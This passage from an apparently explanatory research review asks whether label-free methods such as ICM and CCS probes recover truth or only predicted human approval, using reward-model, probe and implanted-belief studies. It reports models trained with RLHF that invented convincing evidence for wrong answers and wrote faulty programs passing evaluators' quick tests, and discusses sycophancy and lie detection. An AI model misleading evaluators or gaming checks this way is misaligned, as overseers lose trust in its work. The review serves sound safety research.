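The correct answer has the higher average score if more than about 24% of the other participants are correct. That threshold is below a majority but above the 10% the expert expected, much as under the surprisingly popular rule. A fringe belief would have the same advantage if it were more common than expected.

The results by subject suggest this advantage is unreliable in practice. The correlation between average peer-prediction score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Shared misconceptions could produce a negative correlation in general knowledge, but the experiments didn't test for them. The deceptive participants were told to lie, so their answers differed from what the honest copies believed. If all the copies held the same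 misconception, reporting it would count as honest under the theorems.

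## Do label-free reward models measure quality or predicted approval?

Developers train assistants with reward models, which take a request and a reply and output a score. The usual way to build one is to collect pairs of replies, label the better reply in each pair, and adjust the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ until this formula predicts the labels well:

$$P(A\text{ is better than }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

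Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to write replies that score highly.

If people supply the labels, a reward model's score predicts their approval. A label-free method relies on how the pretrained model already ranks replies, and that ranking could be based on an estimate of each reply's quality or a prediction of how much people would like it. Both kinds of ranking obey ICM's rule that A and B can't each be better than the other, and both favour the same reply in most everyday comparisons.

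*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that people often call "reward": correctness as experts with unlimited time would judge it, approval from individual raters in a hurry, and the automatic score used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A higher automatic score, or even higher approval, doesn't guarantee that the answers are more often correct.

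### How well do ICM's labels match the answer keys?

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama 3.1 models on 2,000 to 2,600 items labeled by ICM, and compared them with models fine-tuned on other labels. They used the 8-billion-parameter model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter one for the other two datasets. The table gives accuracy on new items. (The CCS figures come from a probe, with its layer and direction chosen to give the best score.)

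| Dataset | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |

GSM8K comes closest to measuring correctness because its key depends on the final answer and the intermediate steps, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with a worked solution. The TruthfulQA result is harder to interpret because the consistency rule may leak the answers.

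On Alpaca, the only one of the three datasets that resembles reward modelling, ICM beat human labels by 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. The answer key is the majority vote of four people, while each human training label comes from one person, so a method that predicted typical approval could score higher than human labels without measuring quality. Suppose each person chooses the generally preferred reply 70% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect predictor of the general preference would match the majority of four people 78% of the time, with ties broken at random, while a fifth person would match that majority only 61% of the time. Training on many single votes averages out some of this noise, so the real difference should be smaller.

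Another experiment suggests that ICM's mistakes follow a pattern. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. When they used each set as examples in a prompt, ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. That understanding could be of quality or of what people like. Nobody has reported whether ICM's errors favored replies that people tend to overrate.

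### An assistant trained without human labels

For their largest experiment, Wen and colleagues used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs of replies. The question for every pair was whether "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". These pairs were too long to fit into one prompt, so they changed the method:

1. The pretrained model labels every pair.
2. If labels contradict each other, the most confident one stays and the others change to agree with it.
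3. The pairs are divided into groups. For each group, a copy of the model trains on the labels of all the other groups and then relabels that group.
4. After another check for contradictions, the model trains on the new labels, and the process repeats from step 3.

This version still makes labels predictable from one another, but it has no step that compares total scores and rejects bad changes, so it is closer to bootstrapping than to the original search.

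Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-grade human labels. They used each to train an assistant over 250,000 rounds of maths, coding and instruction-following tasks. A production-grade reward model based on Claude 4 Opus then scored the assistants' replies to prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. It also learned faster, including 2.5 times as fast on chat.

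Wen and colleagues claimed more in the first version of the paper, reporting that a label-free reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku was 75.0% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. An assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with the label-free model won 60% of comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart. Both assistants had only 20,000 rounds of training and were far behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of comparisons against the human-supervised one.

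The later version suggests that the advantage depended on using a weak model. With 5,000 pairs, label-free reward models were slightly more accurate than human-supervised ones for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but less accurate on average for Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM still improved with the stronger model, from 69% to 79%, but human supervision improved more. Wen and colleagues expect label-free training to outperform human supervision once models are far better than people at the tasks.

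### What did the scores measure?

The assistants' scores came from another reward model, so they measure that model's preferences. Wen and colleagues don't describe how it was trained, but if it learned from human preferences, as most such models do, it has some of the same weaknesses as human raters. An assistant that had learned to write appealing replies would then score well even if the replies were no better. For the same reason, the faster learning could reflect either better replies or more appealing ones.

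The two evaluations of Claude 4 Sonnet also don't match. The label-free reward model was less accurate than the human-supervised one at picking the better of two fixed replies, yet the assistants trained with them scored the same. On Chat-hard and Math-debiased, two difficult parts of RewardBench, most of the reward models were near chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. So the scores from the Opus-based model may not reflect differences that show up against an answer key.

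*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) has a similar limitation. It used ICM to label 4,000 examples and trained a reward model that was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate on NormBank, a collection of people's judgments about acceptable behaviour. A human-supervised reward model had similar accuracy. Because the answer key records what people find acceptable, a model that perfectly predicted their approval would score 100%.

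### Why were maths and code weaker?

Wen and colleagues suspect that human labels are better on tasks with clear answers. They add that a label-free method can't exceed the model's existing ability, so good outside labels should sometimes give better results.

The results would also make sense if the reward model predicted approval. In casual conversation, a reply that people like is usually good. But a proof or a program can look good and still be wrong, so a model of approval would be least useful there.

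The GSM8K result is some evidence against this explanation, because ICM's labels were nearly as good as the answer key for judging mathematical solutions. But in that task the model judged directly whether each solution was correct, and the consistency rule kept it from accepting two different answers to one problem. In the assistant experiment, it judged every kind of reply by the same broad criterion, "more helpful, harmless, and honest," which may lead it to consider tone and presentation as well as correctness.

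Asking about each quality separately could test this. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), a study of how to evaluate reward models, uses separate prompts to ask which reply is more correct, helpful, harmless or coherent. If ICM relabeled the maths and code pairs using only the correctness question and the results improved, the broad question would be part of the problem. Otherwise, limited ability would be a more likely explanation.

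### Poems about the sun

ICM did no better than chance in the poem-ranking task, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The task description asked only which poem was better. Anthropic states in its summary of the research that the algorithm has no way to discover such a preference.

This result is less obvious than it seems, because the sun rule is very easy to follow. A model shown dozens of labels that fit the rule could probably work it out and predict the rest. If it gave each of 100 labels a probability of 0.99, their mutual predictability would be about −1. For 100 labels based on ordinary poetic quality, each predicted with a probability of 0.7, it would be about −36. With these invented figures, the sun labeling would score far higher, and a perfect search would return it.

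The actual search starts with a few random labels and then chooses whichever label the model finds most likely. The word "better" therefore steers it towards the model's usual idea of a good poem, and it may never get close to the sun rule. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the preference not being salient, but they don't report the sun labeling's score. Without that score, we can't tell whether another labeling scored higher or the search missed the sun rule.

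In either case, the labels reflect an idea of quality that the model learned from other people's writing, not the taste of the person running the method. This doesn't settle whether the labels track quality or approval, because a personal taste, such as a love of poems about the sun, is neither. Developers with unusual requirements therefore have to state them. Wen and colleagues propose that people write down principles and use ICM to label which reply follows each one better. People would still have to check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

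### When people approve of wrong answers

The difference between quality and approval matters more after reinforcement learning, because the assistant learns to write whatever scores highly. Suppose a reward model's score is $r=q+a$, where $q$ is quality and $a$ is appeal, both measured from their averages. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, the expected quality of a reply with score $r$ is

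$$E[q\mid r]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_a^2}\,r$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ are their variances. If appeal has three times the variance of quality, this reward model still picks the higher-quality reply in 67% of pairs. But when an assistant's score rises because it selects higher-scoring replies, only a quarter of the gain is in quality.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect with real evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments. The table shows the results after training. False positives are wrong answers that evaluators accepted, and they are counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

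| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on public chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests. In contrast, models rewarded for true correctness became more accurate and misled people much less often.

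This study is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward models never saw the passages. The model being trained therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and got no extra reward for giving it, so it had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

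Chandna and colleagues restored the full passages for the version that used public chatbot votes, switched to a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance without falling, so restoring the text explains most of the improvement. They did not repeat the human study or test the other two versions, but they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

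The human results still show that people accept many wrong answers when they have little time and the answers are persuasive. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' study, evaluators' verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.59 with passing two simple tests but only 0.49 with correctness, so the evaluators were judging something closer to whether a program passes a quick check. Chandna and colleagues found that rewarding apparent quality can improve correctness when the reward model has the information to check it. Approval is therefore least reliable on work that is hard to check, which is where developers would most want to use label-free methods.

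### Are label-free methods drawn to agreement?

Canavan and colleagues tested whether label-free methods are affected by a hint of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Each item had one correct and one incorrect solution to a GSM8K problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Mentioning the character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2.

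Agreement was therefore a stronger distraction than formatting, even on problems with definite answers. But the methods may have responded to words in the prompt, as with Alice's stated verdicts, without predicting what anyone would like. The experiment also didn't include ICM.

A test with online comments is more encouraging for prompting methods. When the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, the labels from most methods matched toxicity at least as well as they matched explicitness. Only bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched explicitness better. The result suggests that prompting can sometimes keep the intended meaning. A reward model that has to distinguish "harmless" from "polite" faces a similar problem.

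Canavan and colleagues also mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, which have no correct label. All the label-free methods assigned about as much confidence to their scores for the opinions as to those for the maths, so the opinion scores must have measured something other than correctness. The mixture was artificial, however, and some methods partly separated the items by source dataset. A reward model with this flaw would push an assistant towards one side of a political disagreement as strongly as towards the right answer to a maths problem.

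None of these experiments trained a reward model on ICM's labels and then checked whether it preferred flattering replies.

### What result would decide the question?

The decisive cases are pairs in which people prefer the worse reply. Suppose they make up 10% of a dataset. Two ideal reward models would then get the following scores:

| What the reward model measures | Agreement with human votes | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy where the votes are wrong |
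|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Approval | 100% | 90% | 0% |

When human votes are the answer key, as in Alpaca, the better measure of quality scores lower. Only the last column clearly separates quality from predicted approval. Faulty programs that evaluators accepted would be good material for such pairs, because thorough tests can show which program is correct without relying on human opinion.

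A low score in that column could also mean that the model can't recognise the better program. To rule this out, researchers would need to train a second reward model on correct labels, starting from the same pretrained model, and confirm that it does well on new pairs of this kind. If the second model did well and the label-free model still chose the programs people had wrongly accepted, that would be strong evidence that the label-free model predicts approval. If the label-free model chose the correct programs most of the time, predicted approval could not explain its choices.

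## How can a method be tested where popular belief is false?

If popular belief is right on 90% of the items in a dataset, a method that tracks it perfectly scores 90% on truth. A high score alone therefore doesn't show which of the two the method has found. The informative items are the disputed ones, where truth and popular belief give different labels. Let $d$ be the share of disputed items, $a$ the method's accuracy on the other items and $t$ its accuracy on the disputed ones. Then

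$$\text{overall accuracy}=(1-d)\,a+d\,t$$

If a tenth of the items are disputed, they can change the overall accuracy by at most 10 points. The table compares three imaginary methods on such a dataset.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Agrees with truth on disputed items | Agrees with popular belief on disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces popular belief perfectly | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the truth, with random errors on 12% of items | 88% | 88% | 12% |
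| Is right on all undisputed items and guesses on the rest | 95% | 50% | 50% |

The second method is the only one that follows the truth on disputed items, and it has the lowest overall accuracy.

A test also needs many disputed items. If a method gets 60 out of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 50% to 70%, so it may be doing no better than chance. If it gets 60% of 400 items right, the interval is about 55% to 65%.

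With true-or-false labels, any third candidate for what a method detects must match either truth or popular belief on each item where those two differ. If the true statements in a dataset tend to contain the word "not", for example, a method that detects "not" will seem to follow the truth. Researchers should therefore report the method's agreement with every candidate and include items on which truth differs from all the others.

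Probes like CCS need another precaution. They sort statements into two groups, and researchers usually decide which group counts as true by picking the option that gives higher accuracy. If popular belief is false on every item in the dataset, a probe that reproduced popular belief would score 0%, but picking the more accurate option would reverse its answers and raise its score to 100%. To avoid this, researchers have to decide which group counts as true using items where truth and popular belief agree.

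### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has many disputed items. *MechELK* (2026) describes it as 817 questions in 38 categories, on which models trained on human text tend to produce falsehoods. But because it concentrates on misconceptions, it is exposed to the reversal problem. Wen and colleagues report 63% for CCS on TruthfulQA, but they used the better-scoring direction, so the result doesn't show whether the probe originally pointed towards the truth or the misconceptions.

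A method could also do well on this test by relying on surface cues, rejecting whatever sounds like folklore. Adding questions where the popular answer is correct, or where a strange-sounding claim is true (bananas are berries), would expose such a method.

Using only one reply per question would keep ICM's consistency rule from leaking the answers. A harder problem is that the dataset has been public since 2021, so later web text used to train a model may include the answers.

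### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created models with known errors instead of looking for natural misconceptions. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 41 = 74 and rejects 64. On questions about whether one sentence implies another, his answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never".

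Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, applied them to Bob's, and scored them only on questions where the two characters disagree. The probes mostly still gave Alice's correct answers, even though the model output Bob's wrong ones. The best method, a probe trained with labels on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts.

A harder experiment tested the probes on the most difficult quarter of Bob's questions. The measure was

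$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor, 0.53 on average, is the score of a probe trained on Bob's own labels. The ceiling, 0.87, is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts.

| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easiest quarter | 75% |
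| CCS | Alice's easiest quarter | 54% |
| PCA on pair differences | Alice's easiest quarter | 54% |
| CCS | All questions from both characters | 15% |
| PCA on pair differences | All questions from both characters | 36% |

The last two rows are closest to how people would want to use a label-free method, and they show by far the worst results. In the rows above them, CCS and PCA found their directions without using correct answers, but they benefited from someone choosing contexts in which the model was truthful. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. They do like that CCS and PCA probes rarely switched to following the model's output in Bob's contexts, which labeled probes sometimes did at later layers.

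The results also depended on how the prompts were worded. On Mistral-7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions in a single prompt format, but about −1% when the format varied. Ending every prompt with the same question about factual correctness raised this to 52%.

Quirky models have known correct answers and a known set of false answers that a method might find instead. But the model learned Bob's errors in a short round of fine-tuning that tied them to his name, whereas models learn popular misconceptions from a huge number of ordinary documents. The fine-tuning also trained the model to answer correctly in Alice's contexts, which may have made truth easier to find than it is in a pretrained model.

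*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses role-play in a similar way, testing whether probes can recover a model's usual answer while it plays a character who denies the facts. To make sure the model knows the answer, the study samples five replies from the ordinary assistant and discards the question if they don't agree with the truth. This check is sensible for lie detection, but in a test of label-free methods it would remove every question on which the assistant repeats a popular misconception, including any where the model has the right answer but doesn't give it.

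Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. Both ordinary questioning and methods that read the model's activations could recover the word. The experiment separates what a model knows from what it outputs. But there is no popular belief about the secret word, so the experiment can't show whether a method finds the truth or common opinion.

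### Features that beat the truth

Canavan and colleagues built their datasets around features that models already pick up from ordinary text. They ran these tests on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The methods included plain prompting, prompting with random or bootstrapped labels, CCS, PCA, and a labeled probe trained on the easy task of identifying the larger of two numbers. They also tried ensembles and mixtures of labeled and unlabeled training.

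The strongest competitors were a professor's agreement with one of the GSM8K solutions, political stance in LIAR, and toxicity in Civil Comments, a set of comments from a news site. The professor's agreement lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 points.

Canavan and colleagues also asked whether claims from LIAR and Civil Comments were left-wing. Every method then matched political stance better than correctness, as it should. The methods could therefore find a feature in these claims, but they usually found political stance even when the question was about correctness. Cluster normalisation, Laurito and colleagues' proposed fix, made no appreciable difference in the test with the professor's opinion.

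The competing features in GSM8K and LIAR are uncorrelated with correctness. If each is also evenly balanced, a method that follows the competing feature perfectly scores 50% on correctness, and reversing its answers still gives 50%. Canavan and colleagues chose each unsupervised probe's direction by its score, but with this design that choice can't make a probe for political stance appear to succeed.

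They also found that only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. When they mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer, bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct.

None of these competitors is a popular answer to the question. A claim's political stance isn't an opinion about whether the claim is correct, although partisans may treat it as one. The professor gives a rival answer, but it appears in the prompt, as Alice's stated verdicts did.

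### Implanted false facts

Researchers can also teach a model a false claim and check whether a probe classifies it as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways of teaching such claims: stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the claim as true. The claims ranged from plausible events to absurdities such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

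Direct editing worked poorly. Prompting changed how Llama 3.3 70B answered related questions, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Synthetic documents had a deeper effect, and for most facts the model still defended the claim even when told to answer "according to what you actually believe".

Despite this difference in behaviour, an ordinary truth probe gave similar results for claims given in a prompt and claims taught with documents. It usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. A probe can therefore label a statement "true" because it is stated as fact in the prompt, even if the model's answers will soon stop supporting it.

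Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, which they had taught 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They trained probes to separate false from true statements on 59 topics and tested them on one left out. The probes detected most of the falsehoods taught with documents, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even the successful detections may not show that the model disbelieved the statements, because the probe partly relied on how normal or statistically typical a statement seemed.

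A useful test of label-free methods would need a model that retains both the correct answer and the information that most people believe something else. Implanting a false claim may not produce such a model. If the documents replace the correct fact, the false claim becomes the model's own estimate, and a method that returns it has done as well as it can. If implanting fails because the claim is absurd, the truth was probably easy to find anyway.

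Researchers could build such a model by training it on documents in which most writers repeat a mistake and a few report good evidence against it. They could then vary how common the mistake is and see when a label-free method starts to return it. They would still have to check what the model itself had concluded. Slocum and colleagues cite evidence that models resolve conflicting claims by how often each one appears or by how trustworthy its source seems, and these two cues could favour opposite answers.

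Recent work makes tests with many false facts easier to run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model based on Qwen3-8B to treat whatever appears inside a special tag in the prompt as its own knowledge. An answer counted as a success if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Researchers could use such a model to test each statement with and without the false fact in the prompt, while keeping the weights the same.

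They also measured how often the model's activations pointed towards words such as "false" and "mistaken" while it answered. The original model's activations pointed towards these words much more often when the prompt contained a false fact, but the trained model's did not, so there may again be no correct belief left to recover within a single prompt. When a user pushed back, the implanted beliefs were weaker than those from separate fine-tuning.

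### What people used to believe

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separate truth from belief using ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. Their main comparison is between two kinds of statement, and they wrote 120 of each kind for each figure or character. Both kinds are false today and cover similar topics, but the character would have believed one kind, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, and rejected the other. A probe that tracked only truth should score both kinds alike.

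Sturgeon and colleagues used a labeled probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They found that role-play changes the model's answers much more than its activations. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character raised the scores of falsehoods that people once believed by only 0.05. More thorough character training raised them by 0.12.

However, these falsehoods scored 0.43 rather than 0 after the first kind of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning added only 0.05, the original model's probe probably already gave them nearly 0.4. The probe may respond partly to whether people have believed a claim, or to how plausible it sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

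Prompting seems to have affected truth probes less here than in Slocum and colleagues' study. This may be because their prompts asserted a particular false fact as persuasively as possible, while the prompts here described a character to play.

These statements could also be used to test CCS or ICM, but the results would answer only part of the question. Well-informed people today know there is no luminiferous aether, so a method that predicted their beliefs would also label every statement correctly.

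### Models trained only on old text

A model trained on no recent text removes this difficulty, because the mistakes of its period appear in its training text as current popular beliefs. Such a model should also work better than a modern one told to imitate the past. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model of this kind, cites an argument that prompting and fine-tuning don't remove anachronisms.

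The largest example in English may be talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text published before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on recent web text.

Continental drift could serve as a test case. In 1930, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, but evidence from matching coastlines and fossils had already been published. If a label-free method applied to talkie marked the idea true, it would not be repeating the majority view in talkie's training text. If it marked the idea false on talkie and true on the modern twin, it would be following the consensus in each model's training text, although talkie might also have lacked enough evidence to reach the right answer. No such test appears to have been published.

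One obstacle is leakage. A modern introduction or footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer, and the method would then seem to have found a truth that people of the period had missed. Despite filtering, talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. *Lüshi-1840* points out that removing obvious markers of later text shows only that the cleaning rules were applied, not that the collection is clean.

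The other obstacle is the models' ability. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text up to 1913 and used ARC, a set of school science questions, to compare several models trained on old text.

| Model | Text up to | ARC, easy questions | ARC, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' model | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
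| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the hard questions, the 1913 model scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Some of the gap comes from modern vocabulary and facts, and some from poor scans. Levine and colleagues found that training on conventional machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human ones, or 70% after simple cleaning. A model this weak might fail to recognize evidence for an unpopular truth even if that evidence is in its training text.

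### What would a decisive test need?

A test that could show whether a method returns truth or predicted human belief would need these properties:

- **Disputed and undisputed items.** It needs hundreds of items where popular belief is wrong, plus others where it is right, so that researchers can fix a probe's direction and catch methods that simply reject popular answers.
- **Measured popular belief.** A survey should establish what people think about each item, since researchers may misjudge which mistakes are common.
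- **An answer key that doesn't rest on opinion.** Calculation, experiment or thorough testing should settle each item.
- **A model that knows the answer.** A probe or model trained on correct labels should do well on new disputed items.
- **Naturally learned beliefs.** The model should have picked up the misconception from ordinary text, without a name or statement in the prompt to trigger it.
- **Matched wording.** Length, negation and tone should not predict which statements are true.

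Each existing testbed lacks at least one of these.

| Testbed | What it separates truth from | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Matched wording, enough undisputed items, and an answer key the model can't have read |
| Quirky models | Bob's errors | Naturally learned false beliefs |
| Canavan and colleagues' datasets | Stance, toxicity, a stated opinion | A popular answer to the same question |
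| Secret-word models | The model's output | Popular belief of any kind |
| Implanted facts | Claims in synthetic documents or prompts | Assurance that the model still has the correct answer |
| Historical role-play | Past beliefs | Conflict between truth and present-day belief |
| Old-text models | The beliefs of a period | A capable model and proof that no later text leaked in |

Prelec and colleagues' survey about state capitals would be an easy place to start. It measured what people believe, its questions have factual answers, and its statements all have the same form. A capable model has certainly learned that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, so if a label-free method still chose Philadelphia, that would be strong evidence that the method predicts what people say. Choosing Harrisburg would be weaker evidence that it finds the truth, because atlases and encyclopedias print the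 right answer so often that a method could get it by predicting what texts say.

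## Can a few trusted labels pick out truth among the candidates?

A method doesn't have to single out the truth if it can produce a short list that includes it, because a few trusted labels could then pick the right entry. Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, proposed this in 2022. His argument has four steps:

1. A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. Predicting text often requires an estimate of what is true and of what a person would say. It rarely requires an estimate of what Bill Gates would say, unless the text brings him up.
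2. Researchers can find all of these features by searching for one with a low consistency loss, then for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.
3. One of the features is the model's own estimate.
4. A few bits of information are enough to identify it.

Each bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so it can halve the number of candidates. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits would remain (two to eight candidates), but thought even ten bits (1,024 candidates) would probably be manageable.

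Labels would be much more useful if the list of candidates were short. When every labeling is possible, knowing the labels for some questions doesn't help answer the rest. But if the model holds only eight candidates, a few labels can rule out seven of them, and the remaining one gives the answers to all the other questions.

### How many candidates are there?

Farquhar and colleagues reject the first step because they expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups and famous people. Their Alice experiments don't settle the disagreement, since Burns makes an exception for people introduced in the prompt, as Alice was. A capable model might also simulate someone who agrees with it about everything except the question being asked, because working out what would follow if it were wrong is a useful way to reason.

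Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tried a search much like the one in step 2. He trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, requiring each one's direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy had fallen only slightly by the twentieth. Combinations of these probes often worked well too. Including or leaving out each of the 20 directions gives $2^{20}$ combinations, so Roger concluded that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits.

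One of the CCS researchers replied that 20 directions may not give 20 different sets of answers. Suppose a model stores truth in 20 separate numbers, all +1 for a true statement and all −1 for a false one. Twenty probes that each read a different one of these numbers would be perpendicular to each other, yet they would all give every statement the same, correct label.

Another of Roger's results fits this reply. When he removed the direction from the average false statement to the average true one, the accuracy of CCS and labeled probes fell to about 50%. This is only weak evidence that the model stores one truth-like feature many times over, because a reader of the post saw the same drop in artificial data built with two independent useful features.

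Agreement between the probes would be more informative than their accuracy. Two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% could agree on anywhere from 83% to 99% of the questions, and Roger doesn't report how often his probes agree. His datasets also contain standard questions that people can mostly answer, so results on them can't separate truth from human belief.

The search itself needs a reliable way to recognise a truth-like feature, and low loss may not be one. On questions outside the training set, the loss of Roger's probes was sometimes above 0.2, which a probe could achieve by outputting 0.4 for every text. Accuracy isn't a strong sign either, because untrained probes with random directions averaged 75% on some easy datasets. (As usual, he could reverse a probe's answers if they scored below 50%.)

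### How many labels would it take?

Suppose there are $k$ candidates, one of them always right, and each of the others differs from it on a share $\varepsilon$ of the items. A wrong candidate survives one random correct label with probability $1-\varepsilon$. After $m$ labels, the chance that any wrong candidate is left is at most

$$(k-1)(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

With eight candidates and a difference of 20%, 30 labels bring this down to $7\times0.8^{30}=0.9\%$. The table shows how many random labels it takes to get below 1% in other cases.

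| Candidates | Bits | Wrong ones differ from truth on 20% of items | Wrong ones differ on 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 30 labels | 325 labels |
| 1,024 | 10 | 52 labels | 571 labels |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 83 labels | 915 labels |

Even Roger's 20 bits would therefore require fewer than 100 labels if the wrong candidates were wrong often enough. The number of candidates matters less than how closely the wrong ones match the truth. A model that simulates hundreds of people is a problem mainly because some of those people may be right about almost everything.

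Researchers can further reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which items to label. If they can always find an item that half of the remaining candidates classify as true and half as false, three labels cut eight candidates to four, then two, then one. Even without such splits, seven labels are enough, because each label on a disputed item eliminates at least one candidate.

These figures assume that one candidate is never wrong, but a model's own estimate contains errors, so researchers would have to compare scores instead of eliminating a candidate at its first mistake. Suppose only two candidates are left, the model's estimate and human belief. They disagree on 20% of the items, and the model's estimate is right on three quarters of those. It takes 19 labels on disputed items to give the model's estimate a 99% chance of scoring higher. If the items were chosen at random, it would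 take about 95 labels, because only one in five items is disputed.

### When people can label only what they already know

The calculation also assumes that trusted labels are available for any item. People can usually supply them only for questions they can answer, and on those questions the truth and human belief agree. The human-belief candidate then matches every label, so the 0.8 in the calculation becomes 1, and adding labels doesn't reduce the probability that this candidate matches them all. A thousand labels on questions like whether whales are mammals would not separate the two candidates, even if they disagreed on a fifth of all questions.

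Asking people to label the items on which the candidates disagree could make things worse. If one of those items is whether red angers bulls, and the labeler wrongly believes it does, the label eliminates the true candidate and keeps the one that matches popular belief. Thirty random labels from people who hold the popular view on every item would eliminate the true candidate 99.9% of the time.

When two candidates agree on every labeled item, a method's inductive biases may still lead it to choose the right one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, the labels for Alice's prompts could not separate the correct answer from the model's output, yet the probes mostly stayed correct on Bob's prompts. This is encouraging, but the researchers needed correct labels for Bob's questions to know that the probes had succeeded.

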